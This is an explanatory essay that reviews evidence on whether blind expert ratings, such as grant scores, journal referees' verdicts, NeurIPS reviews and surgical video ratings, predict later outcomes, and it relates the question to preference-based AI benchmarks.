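# Do blind expert ratings of professional work predict how it turns out later?

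## What the question asks

In expert review, people who know a field judge a piece of work, usually before anyone has used it. Referees score a manuscript before most other scientists have read it, and committees rank grant proposals before the research begins. Clients accept consultants' reports months before they act on them. Psychologists and researchers who study science have asked for decades how well these early judgements match what happens later. The answer now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers measure their systems partly by asking professionals which of two finished pieces of work they prefer.

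Suppose a city commissions reports from two consultancies on whether to replace its late-evening bus routes with minibuses that passengers book by phone. Three experienced transport planners read both reports with the firms' names removed, and all three prefer the one that recommends the switch. It is well organised, presents its cost forecasts in one clean table and gives firm advice. The city follows that advice. A year later, either evening ridership is up and each trip costs less, or older passengers have stopped travelling and the council is bringing the old routes back.

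The planners' verdict shows at least what they liked on the day they read it. It may also reflect quality that someone could have checked that day, given the time, such as whether the cost table adds up, whether the studies in the footnotes exist, and whether the passenger counts leave out the summer holidays. And it may predict later value, meaning what the city gains or loses by using the report. Preference, checkable quality and later value often go together, since careful people tend to produce work that is both accurate and pleasant to read. But a report with a botched table can still recommend the right thing, and one with no errors can give bad advice because fuel prices fell and people went back to their cars.

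A similar case arose in Australia in 2025, when a government department published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte. Paoli reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited a law professor with a book outside their field. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong, agreed to repay part of the fee and issued a corrected version, but said the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. Anyone could have found the false references on the day of publication. Deloitte's defence is about whether the advice was sound, and checking footnotes cannot settle that, although an invented source gives the advice no support.

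### The terms

The bus report is a *deliverable*, a finished piece of professional work handed over for use, such as a report, spreadsheet, design or code change. The planners did a *blind review*, in which nobody tells the judges who or what produced the work. A *review-time rating* is any score or preference an expert gives before others have used or tested the deliverable. The planners gave a *pairwise preference*, which means they chose the better of two deliverables for the same task. The *later outcome* is whatever people measure once the work is in use. For the city that means ridership and cost, but in other fields it might be surgical complications, citations, sales or software defects.

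*Predictive validity* is the strength of the relation between review-time ratings and a later outcome. The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished it from concurrent validity by when the researcher obtains the criterion, an independent measure used to check the test. If the city had auditors count the errors in both reports on the day the panel met, comparing those counts with the panel's choice would test concurrent validity. Comparing the choice with ridership a year later would test predictive validity, and a panel could do well on one comparison and badly on the other. Either study would need many reports, because chance can make a good panel look bad or a poor one look good on a single choice.

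Cronbach and Meehl remarked that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something he does care about. Likewise, a panel's preference matters to most clients only for what it may predict about how the work turns out. Brochures and sales pitches are exceptions because they have to please on first reading, so the preference of the right readers is close to being the outcome itself.

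### Agreement and blinding

*Reliability* is the extent to which independent judges of the same work agree, or to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. All three planners chose the same report, but they could still all be wrong. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out that reliability and validity are both forms of agreement between measurements. Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, while validity is agreement between very different ones. Three planners with similar training, reading the same pages, come close to being one method used three times. If all of them take a clean table as a sign of sound figures, they will all make the same mistake when a clean table contains bad figures.

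Campbell and Fiske illustrated the gap with data that Kelley and Krey had published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the ratings were fairly reliable, with coefficients from 0.74 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. But the ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with scores for the same trait on a word-association test. Ratings of *different* traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, as would be expected if each child had mostly recorded a general impression of a classmate, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. The word-association test was itself unreliable, with coefficients of 0.28 to 0.42, which probably explains part of the mismatch, but the consistency of the ratings alone would not have revealed a problem.

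Judges may disagree and still know something about the work. Benda and Engels (2011), in *The predictive validity of peer review*, observe that journal referees often comment on different aspects of a paper and so reach different verdicts without really contradicting each other. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, writes that training leads specialists to notice different things, especially in work at the edge of what their field knows. A planner who knows fares and a planner who knows disability access may disagree about the bus report, and the city could learn more from their disagreement than from matching ratings by two fare experts. Still, low agreement limits what one expert's rating can predict, because a score that would change with a different reader cannot predict any outcome very closely.

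Blinding removes the names, so a planner cannot favour a famous firm or a friend. But style can still affect the verdict, for instance by revealing the author. In *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, professionals compare AI deliverables with human ones. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the filenames but left the writing unchanged. They conceded that graders might still have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes, or Anthropic's Claude by its first-person phrasing.

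Style can also influence a judge who doesn't know who wrote what. Patwardhan and colleagues report that their graders often considered structure, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. *Polish* means qualities of presentation, such as wording, layout, confidence and length, that can change while the substance stays the same. Taking the author's name off a report removes none of it. Some polish is useful, because a council can act faster on a table it understands. But a panel may struggle to tell whether a report is clear because its authors understood buses or because they hired a good designer.

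### Why the evidence comes mostly from science

Researchers have studied this question far more often at journals and funding agencies than at consultancies, largely because both the ratings and the later results are recorded in science. Agencies keep reviewers' scores, and the papers and patents that follow acknowledge their grants, so anyone can count the citations. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) started with the scores of 2,063 applications to one research programme and tracked citations of the 227 projects that won funding. The evidence has a serious gap, because the other 1,836 applications left no comparable record.

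Journals partly fill this gap. According to the literature that Benda and Engels reviewed, more than half of the manuscripts that a journal rejects on first submission later appear elsewhere, so researchers can compare what happened to accepted and rejected work. Economics has better records still, because economists commonly post drafts before publication. Matt Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes how Card and DellaVigna used those drafts to trace citations for about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals, whether or not the journals accepted them. Consultants' reports have no comparable record. Clients often keep them private, few people record what a panel thought of them, and the city in the bus example will never find out what would have happened if it had followed the losing report's advice.

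Peer review also suits the question because it already involves a forecast. This is clear for grant proposals, but Boudreau argues that it is also true of finished manuscripts, because reviewers assess whether a study looks plausible and rigorous without rerunning it, and its importance emerges only through later use. The planners were in much the same position. Peer review is still an imperfect fit, because citations measure the attention that other scientists pay to a paper, and Benda and Engels consider them unreliable for any individual paper, though informative about large groups of papers. A spreadsheet for an accounts department can be tested much more directly, by whether it produces the right totals next quarter.

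AI has made the question more pressing because so much of its evaluation now rests on preference. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), experienced professionals mark each AI deliverable as better than, as good as or worse than the work of a person in their own occupation. The summary figure is a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that one side wins, which developers report with or without ties. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of economic output per unit of energy, treats a win as value delivered, crediting an AI system with a dollar value whenever its deliverable wins or ties against an expert's. Another AI model is the judge in its main analysis, and nobody uses the deliverables in either study.

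Few studies have tried to connect the grades with anything measured later. One of them, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), found that larger gains on the benchmark went with faster growth in business use of the company's most capable models. The correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few department types, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Growing use also shows only that people chose the models more often, not that the resulting work turned out well.

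### Three positions

One position is that expert ratings help predict how work turns out later. Clancy concludes from the larger studies that proposals and papers with better scores go on to have more impact, though the relationship is modest.

A more sceptical view is that ratings of good work are mostly noise. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones, but doubt that they can pick out the most productive of the sound ones. *Research Funding*, which argues for awarding grants partly by lottery, reports that among top-scoring grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), scores predicted productivity barely better than chance.

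Others suspect that experts reward polish. If so, even perfectly consistent judges could misjudge the substance, and a producer could raise the rating of a piece of work by changing only its presentation.

People who hold the first two positions often look at the same weak correlations but interpret them differently. Agencies mostly fund the applications with the best scores, and a correlation shrinks when researchers can observe only highly rated work, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, found that this effect was substantial at the NIH. They added that the few projects funded despite slightly worse scores were not a random sample, and that the institutes had often negotiated with applicants to fix the faults reviewers found. A weak correlation among funded grants may therefore be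 poor evidence about the reviewers' skill. Sceptics can fairly reply that committees spend most of their effort choosing among good proposals, so skill that shows only when bad proposals are included does not help them much.

The kind of error in the ratings also matters. If the error is noise, planners err in different directions, and the city can improve its verdict by averaging the scores of more planners. If the planners share a taste for polish, adding more of them will increase confidence in the verdict without correcting the mistake. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving some planners the bus report in a plain layout and others the same text in an attractive one.

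Neither remedy helps if the work contained no sign of the outcome. If the minibuses failed because a large employer closed its night shift, no panel could have foreseen that from either report. Boudreau holds that reviewers filter out unacceptable submissions more reliably than they rank the better ones. He attributes much of the difficulty to the task itself, since reviewers must assess new knowledge using existing knowledge.

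The last disagreement is about what happens once producers aim for high ratings. Clean tables and firm advice may have been a fair sign of careful analysis when it took a careful analyst to produce them, but they are a weaker sign when software can add them to any report, regardless of the quality of its figures.

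## The case that expert ratings predict later results

People who trust expert ratings claim that the ratings predict results on average, even if experts are not usually right about any one piece of work. For example, a transport planner who has watched several phone-booking schemes struggle may notice that a ridership forecast assumes every passenger owns a smartphone. A city that follows the flawed report may still do well, because a new housing estate can bring in enough passengers. Across thousands of reports, though, the ones that experienced readers rate highly should lead to better results than the ones they mark down, unless the readers know less than they think.

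### Scores and results at the NIH

In the largest study that Clancy reviews, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) matched the peer-review scores of 137,215 NIH grants, awarded from 1980 to 2008, with the papers and patents that resulted from the grants. All were R01s, the agency's main type of research project grant. Up to three reviewers read each application closely and gave it a preliminary score. The committee then dropped 40 to 50% of the applications, discussed the rest and scored them anonymously. The NIH converted the committee's average score into a percentile, with lower being better. Funded grants had an average percentile of 14, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

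Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years and the citations those papers had received by 2013. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 14.6% fewer papers and 18.6% fewer citations.

That result alone does not show that reviewers can judge a research idea. NIH committees do not work blind, and they must consider the investigator's skill. They could have produced the same pattern by giving good scores to applicants from famous laboratories, who would probably have published well anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared grants with increasingly similar applicants. The table shows the drop in output associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

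| What the compared grants had in common | Drop in papers | Drop in citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond being funded | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Same committee, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also a similar publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also similar degrees, experience, past grants, institution and demographics | 7.3% | 14.8% |

The applicant's publication record accounts for about a fifth of the relation between reviewers' scores and citations. After Li and Agha controlled for it, adjusting for the applicant's other characteristics made almost no difference. This is the best evidence that reviewers learn something from an application that they could not have learned from the applicant's CV. In the Science News article *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, Lars Lefgren, an economist who has studied NIH funding, said that reviewers "do on average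 have a clue."

The scores also kept almost all of their predictive power when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar numbers of past grants, which suggests that committees were not mainly rewarding practised proposal writing. But past grants are only a rough guide to how well someone writes, and a person who writes a persuasive proposal may also write papers that other scientists like to cite. Li and Agha accept that their controls cannot capture every factor like this.

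Scores best predicted the biggest successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers among the most-cited 5% of their year, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents. Patents are a useful check because private firms hold most of the patents that build on NIH-funded papers, and firms have little reason to care which laboratories are fashionable.

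The relation was steepest among the best scores. Grants with percentiles near 0 produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers each than grants near the 10th percentile, a difference equal to the average number of such papers per grant. The difference between grants near the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004. Grants with better scores produced about as many papers in the bottom fifth for citations as other grants did. Reviewers could apparently identify some outstanding projects among good ones without being able to tell which good ones would disappoint.

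Li and Agha's finding seems to contradict Boudreau's view that reviewers are better at filtering out bad work than at ranking good work. But Li and Agha studied only funded grants, after committees had removed most of the weak applications, so they could not observe how well reviewers filtered out bad work. Their finding about the top of the scale is also disputed. Fang and colleagues reanalysed 102,740 of the same grants and concluded that the scores distinguish poorly between them.

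Even on Li and Agha's figures, a committee's score is a weak predictor of how any single grant will turn out. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a drop of 14.8% is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation across grants was 574. The better-scored of two similar grants would still often receive fewer citations. Clancy makes a similar point about the rarest successes. The best-scored proposals were about twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to produce a one-in-a-thousand paper, and he thinks that with a really accurate system they might have been about ten times as likely.

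Studies of funded grants probably understate how well reviewers predict results, because these studies include few applications with poor scores (range restriction). Of the 6,830 new R01 grants in Lindner and Nakamura's study, 97% had scores in the best 30 percentiles. NIH staff had funded about 15% of the grants ahead of applications with better scores, and Li and Agha's data suggest that staff choose these exceptions well. Among the 1% or so of the grants Li and Agha studied that had percentiles worse than 50, citations rose as scores got worse. Successful exceptions make the committees' scores look less predictive than they are, but they also support expert judgement, because experienced agency staff chose them.

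### Proposals that the stimulus rescued

After the 2008 financial crisis, researchers got a partial look at what happens to applications below the funding line. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the US stimulus law of 2009, gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The agency spent part of it on applications that reviewers had judged worth funding but that its normal budget could not cover. The applicants had written their proposals without knowing the money would exist.

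Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these rescued projects with 9,866 that the NIH had funded ordinarily under the same calls for proposals. They measured each project's impact by the citations to its most-cited paper. The rescued projects had 9.9% fewer of these citations, and 13.8% fewer per dollar spent. Clancy, who cites the version published in 2015, puts the first figure at 7%. The rescued projects started later on average, which gave them less time to publish, but the gap was no smaller among projects that began in the same five months.

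Among projects that published anything, 7% of the regular ones, which reviewers had preferred, produced a paper in the sample's most-cited 5%, compared with 4% of the rescued ones. After adjusting for differences between the calls, the two groups were about equally likely to publish nothing. This matches Li and Agha's finding that scores predict which projects will succeed spectacularly better than they predict which will fail.

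But Park and his co-authors also found that the difference between the groups almost disappeared when they controlled for characteristics such as team size, recent funding and the institution's record of winning grants. They suggest that the NIH may have little insight beyond what these characteristics show. If so, an administrator using only that information could have chosen nearly as well as the committees did.

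That result should not be given much weight, because the study measured team size by counting the distinct authors on the papers that each project went on to publish. Team size was the strongest correlate of success, but a project that publishes more papers will usually list more authors, so adjusting for their number removes part of the difference the study set out to explain. Li and Agha avoided this problem by using only information that existed when the committees met, and most of the relation between ratings and later results remained in their data.

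The stimulus comparison has other weaknesses. Park and his co-authors had no access to the scores, so they could not compare projects just above the line with those just below it. Their regular group includes the proposals that reviewers liked best, which makes a gap easier to find. The NIH may also have favoured projects from below the line that could hire people quickly, since the law was meant to create jobs. Still, proposals from below the line did somewhat worse on average once funded, though many of them did well.

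### Papers that journals rejected

Publication in a leading journal brings a paper more readers, so accepted papers might collect more citations even if the editors had chosen them at random. To test whether referees can recognise a paper that others will use, a researcher needs to look at papers that never got this extra readership.

David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) had referees' recommendations for about 30,000 economics submissions. According to Clancy, papers with better recommendations were more likely to end up among the most-cited 2%. The pattern was weaker but still held among papers that the journals rejected. This is the most important test, because the journals' own prestige cannot explain why the rejected papers that referees preferred went on to receive more citations than the others.

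Looking at rejected papers separates the referee's judgement from the effect of being accepted, but not from the author's reputation. With so many drafts already online, a referee can easily find out who wrote a paper and whether people are talking about it, and a well-known author may get both a kinder report and more citations.

Smaller studies of journals also suggest that ratings predict later results, but less clearly. Siler, Lee and Bero followed submissions made in 2003 and 2004 to three medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to Clancy, among 89 papers that the journals reviewed and rejected, better initial scores correlated weakly with more citations later. Among 40 accepted papers, the relation was too weak to distinguish from chance. The journals also rejected the 14 submissions that later became the most cited.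 None of the highly cited papers took more than 500 days to appear elsewhere, so other editors may have seen their value, or their authors may have been quick to resubmit them.

Teplitskiy and Bakanic found no reliable relation between referees' scores and citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. One possible reason is that the referees were judging different qualities from the ones that lead to citations. In a sample of the reports, no referee discussed whether other scholars would cite a paper, and only about 20% of positive comments and 6% of negative ones concerned its choice of topic. Most comments were general impressions, assessments of the argument or specific criticisms.

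This is a reasonable defence of those referees, but it is only convincing if someone has said in advance which outcome the rating should predict. Otherwise, supporters of expert ratings could explain away any failed prediction by saying that the experts were judging something else.

### Surgeons on video

Surgery allows a cleaner test, because raters can watch the work itself and hospitals record what happens to patients. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues published a study of 20 Michigan surgeons who performed laparoscopic gastric bypass. In this operation for severe obesity, the surgeon works through small cuts to make a small pouch from the upper stomach and connect it to the intestine. Each surgeon submitted one video, and at least ten other surgeons rated it without knowing whose it was. They rated skill from 1 (a surgeon in training) to 5 (a master surgeon), on criteria including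 gentleness, handling of instruments, economy of movement and the flow of the operation.

The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Of the patients treated by the five lowest-rated surgeons, 14.5% had a complication such as bleeding or an infection, compared with 5.2% for the five highest-rated. No study of grants or papers has found a difference that would matter as much to the people affected.

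According to the University of Michigan's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success*, the surgeons volunteered and chose their own videos. Few people would submit a bad day's work, yet the raters saw large differences between surgeons. Years of practice do not seem to explain the result, since the top and bottom groups had each been operating for an average of 11 years.

These results call for caution because the study included only twenty surgeons, with five in each group of the main comparison. The ratings also described surgeons rather than single operations, since Birkmeyer and colleagues compared a surgeon's score for one video with the results of many other patients. Some of those patients may have had their surgery before the video was made. If so, the study shows that ratings match a surgeon's record, which is a slightly weaker finding than that they predict later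 results.

In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, a letter to the journal, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) accepted that the link between surgical skill and complications might hold for gastric bypass, but pointed out that surgeons perform this operation in a fairly standard way. They argued that the link might not appear in operations where approaches vary more, since a surgeon with excellent technique can still choose the wrong approach.

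Follow-up studies from the same Michigan group soon found limits to how well the ratings predict outcomes. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, looked at 3,631 patients one year after surgery. Patients of the top-rated surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, and patients of the bottom-rated surgeons 68.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups recovered from sleep apnoea and high blood pressure at about the same rates. Diabetes went away slightly more often among patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8% against 72.8%).

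Scally and his co-authors conclude that long-term results may depend more on other factors than on the surgeon's operating skill. That is plausible, because a patient's weight a year later also reflects diet, exercise and follow-up care. The same ratings of the same videos predicted one outcome well but did not predict weight loss, which is the reason patients have the operation.

The ratings did not predict complications in a related operation either. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) compared the ratings of the 20 bypass videos with the same surgeons' results in sleeve gastrectomy, which removes much of the stomach and leaves a narrow tube. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons, 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group. The top-rated surgeons had no fewer complications than the bottom group although they were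 faster, at 76 minutes per operation against 88, and did more than twice as many weight-loss operations a year.

An obvious explanation is that the raters had watched a different operation. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, tested this by having surgeons rate videos of 25 surgeons performing sleeve gastrectomy. The ratings again varied widely, from 2.73 to 4.60, but still did not predict the overall complication rate. Higher-rated surgeons had slightly more complications, but the correlation of 0.21 could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

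Rates of some specific complications did differ. Surgeons in the top quarter had to operate again on 0.24% of patients, compared with 0.92% in the bottom quarter. Their patients also had fewer haemorrhages (0.85% against 1.27%) and fewer obstructions (0.13% against 0.30%). One would expect poor technique to cause such complications, so the raters probably did see real differences in skill. But the rates differed by only two to seven patients in every thousand. Sleeve gastrectomy is an easier operation than bypass, and serious harm was rare whoever performed it, which left little variation for the ratings to predict.

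### What the successes have in common

The clearest success, the original bypass study, had several advantages. At least ten people rated each video, so one rater's quirks counted for little. They watched someone doing the work instead of reading a description of it, which is also the idea behind work-sample tests in hiring. And the outcome was closely tied to what they rated. Rough handling of tissue can make a patient bleed within days, but it has much less effect on the patient's weight a year later.

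Grant committees have only some of these advantages. A committee's percentile averages many people's scores, but its members are judging research that nobody has done yet, and several years of experiments, staffing changes and luck will affect how often it is cited. It makes sense that their scores predict results much more weakly than the bypass ratings did. Journal referees are somewhere in between, because they read a finished paper but the outcome depends on what other scientists become interested in.

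This explanation fits the pattern, but the studies differ in many ways at once. Nobody has tested it directly by varying, one at a time, the number of raters, how much of the work they can see and how far removed the outcome is. Ratings can also fail to predict outcomes under favourable conditions. The 2019 sleeve study had blind peer ratings, a video of the right operation and an outcome measured within 30 days, but its ratings did not predict complications overall.

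A modest prediction is more useful to someone who has many choices to make. The NIH funds thousands of projects, so a tendency for better-scored grants to earn around 15% more citations adds up to a great deal of research that other scientists use. A patient choosing a surgeon for a bypass makes only one choice, but a gap between 5% and 14.5% is large enough to matter even once. The city with two bus reports is in a weaker position than the NIH or the patient, because it will choose once and its planners have only read about a service that does not exist yet.

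## The case that ratings of good work are mostly noise

Sceptics accept that experts can spot a hopeless grant proposal or a paper whose main proof fails, but doubt that a committee can meaningfully rank the rest. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* describes a study which concluded that reviewers were "unable to differentiate the great proposals from the merely good ones." In the bus example, the planners would be right to reject a report that left drivers out of the budget. But if both remaining reports were competent, the planners' preference between them would be little more useful to the city than a coin toss.

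If the sceptics are right, experts should often disagree about good work, and their scores for it should be poor predictors of how it turns out. Researchers have studied disagreement more than prediction, partly because they don't have to wait years for the results.

### How often reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of agreement between journal referees, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts, was 0.34. About two thirds of the variation therefore came from referees rating the same manuscript differently. Some studies instead used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and it averaged 0.17. Studies of more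 manuscripts tended to find less agreement, so Bornmann and colleagues considered the high figures less credible.

Low agreement between raters may partly reflect the statistic used to measure it. Cohen's kappa can be low even when raters agree about most cases, if nearly all the cases fall into one category. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, used a different version of kappa and found that referees agreed substantially about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject. Despite this agreement, the referees' recommendations had no association with later citations.

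In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, all of which had eventually won funding. The reviewers did not agree at all on which applications were better, in either their scores or their written critiques. Each reviewer consistently turned strengths and weaknesses into a score, but they differed in how they did it, so an application with three listed weaknesses might get a good score from one reviewer and a mediocre score from another. Pier and colleagues concluded that an application's fate seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

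At the real NIH, reviewers also meet to discuss the applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, presented results from recreated panels that held such meetings. They used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels reviewing the same applications was −0.05. The members of each panel had persuaded one another without moving closer to other panels' decisions, so a unanimous panel may feel much surer of its ranking than it should.

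Since all 25 applications were good, Pier's study could not show how reviewers treat weaker ones. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used a wider range of 48 NIH applications. Half had won funding at the first attempt, and the other half were early versions that the NIH had turned down but funded after revision. The researchers replaced the applicants' names with invented ones and recruited 412 scientists to review the applications, with about 26 reading each one. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers, the usual number at the NIH, has a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

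Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anyone can count a person's publications and past grants. They point out that this shortcut can make reviewers agree without making them right. Agreement was especially poor on a proposal's significance, where it would take at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5.

Reviews in real funding decisions look somewhat more reliable than those in these experiments. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from four Norwegian funders that had collected 134,991 reviews. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. These averages are far more reliable than chance, but luck can still play a large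 part in which applications near the funding line succeed.

Reviewers' stable tendencies, such as harshness, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder could do little to reduce it by adjusting harsh reviewers' scores. Hand-picked subject experts disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members did, so choosing more specialised reviewers would not obviously help either.

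Some of this disagreement may be reasonable. *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review* reports that engineers and life scientists care about the same criteria, above all novelty and accuracy, but that individual reviewers weigh them differently. Even so, an applicant's rating depends on which reviewer gets the proposal.

Sceptics claim that experts do worse with good work than with bad, which low agreement overall does not show. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* offers mixed evidence for this claim. Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application cleared a hypothetical funding line for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones, yet their actual scores were further apart for the poorer applications. Scores ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, and any score of 2.0 or higher missed the line, so two reviewers could differ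 by two whole points about a weak application and still agree not to fund it.

### Two committees, the same papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how much a paper's acceptance depended on who reviewed it. They describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

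The chairs picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees. Each committee reviewed all 170 papers without knowing the other's decisions. The authors answered two separate sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee accepted it. Four papers dropped out, and the table shows the decisions on the other 166.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
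|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which alarmed many researchers, whose careers can depend on a few such acceptances.

To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to about 6,000 scores from the whole conference. It treats each score as the sum of three parts:

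score = quality all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, coming from opinions other reviewers did not share. Averaging several reviewers' scores partly cancels out such opinions. Given these variances, the two committees' average scores would have a correlation of about 0.75 if each committee had three independent reviewers, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other when they discussed the papers, as the members of the recreated NIH panels did.

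Seven years later the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers believed that its reviewing had become more random. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference, this time without the reviewers knowing. The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. This count treats as agreement 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is about 27%. About half of the accepted list (50.6%) would have changed with a different committee, almost exactly as in 2014, so the reviewing had apparently not become more random.

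Many of these reversals were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written and received comments on 99 of the disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In another 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the reviewer think the other committee had been right. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed, and on 24 papers the two committees reached unanimous but opposite decisions.

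Measured against chance, the committees in the 2021 experiment agreed equally well on rejections and acceptances, though people often cite these experiments as evidence that experts are good at rejecting and bad at selecting. The second committee upheld 85% of rejections but only 49% of acceptances. Because the conference rejected most papers, a committee deciding at random would have upheld 77% of the rejections and 23% of the acceptances. For both, the actual rate was about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

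Disagreement about the top papers is better evidence for the sceptics. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for a talk or a shorter "spotlight", and agreed on only three. That was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for acceptance overall. But any imprecise score will produce less agreement about the top few papers than about the best quarter. The chairs also considered how many people a talk would interest, which is partly a matter of taste.

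Authors do not seem to judge their own papers much better than the committees do. When two co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time. Software maintainers have also rejected human-written code that their own projects had already accepted. Perhaps there is often no single correct ranking for reviewers to find.

### What became of the conference papers

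Disagreement limits how well one reviewer can predict results, but the average of several reviewers' scores might still predict them. Cortes and Lawrence checked this by counting the citations that papers from the 2014 conference had received by 2021. They used the logarithm of the counts so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the analysis.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' average score and later citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The chairs also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared at other conferences or in journals. The correlation for the traced papers was 0.22. The chairs concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

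This is the closest match to the sceptics' claim in any of the studies, but a correlation of 0.22 means that scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the logarithm of the rejected papers' citations. Reviewers also missed some very influential work, since the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The accepted papers' scores are fairly similar, and this range restriction weakens their correlation with citations, so the gap between 0.05 and 0.22 may exaggerate how much worse reviewers are at judging good papers. Li and Agha found the opposite pattern in NIH grants, where scores predicted citations best at the top of the scale.

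The reviewers also said whether each paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their review. Their answers about impact had a correlation of 0.16 with the accepted papers' citations. Confidence was the best predictor of all, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other scientists then find easier to use and cite. If so, the reviewers' confidence reflected something useful about the papers that their main score did not capture.

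The low correlation for the main score is easier to understand given that the conference wanted the score to reflect the quality of the work, including its rigour, and treated impact as a separate matter. Teplitskiy and Bakanic made a similar argument about the sociology referees whose scores did not predict citations. Their study is weaker evidence for the sceptics because it was so small that it could have missed a correlation of 0.1.

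### Grants in the top fifth

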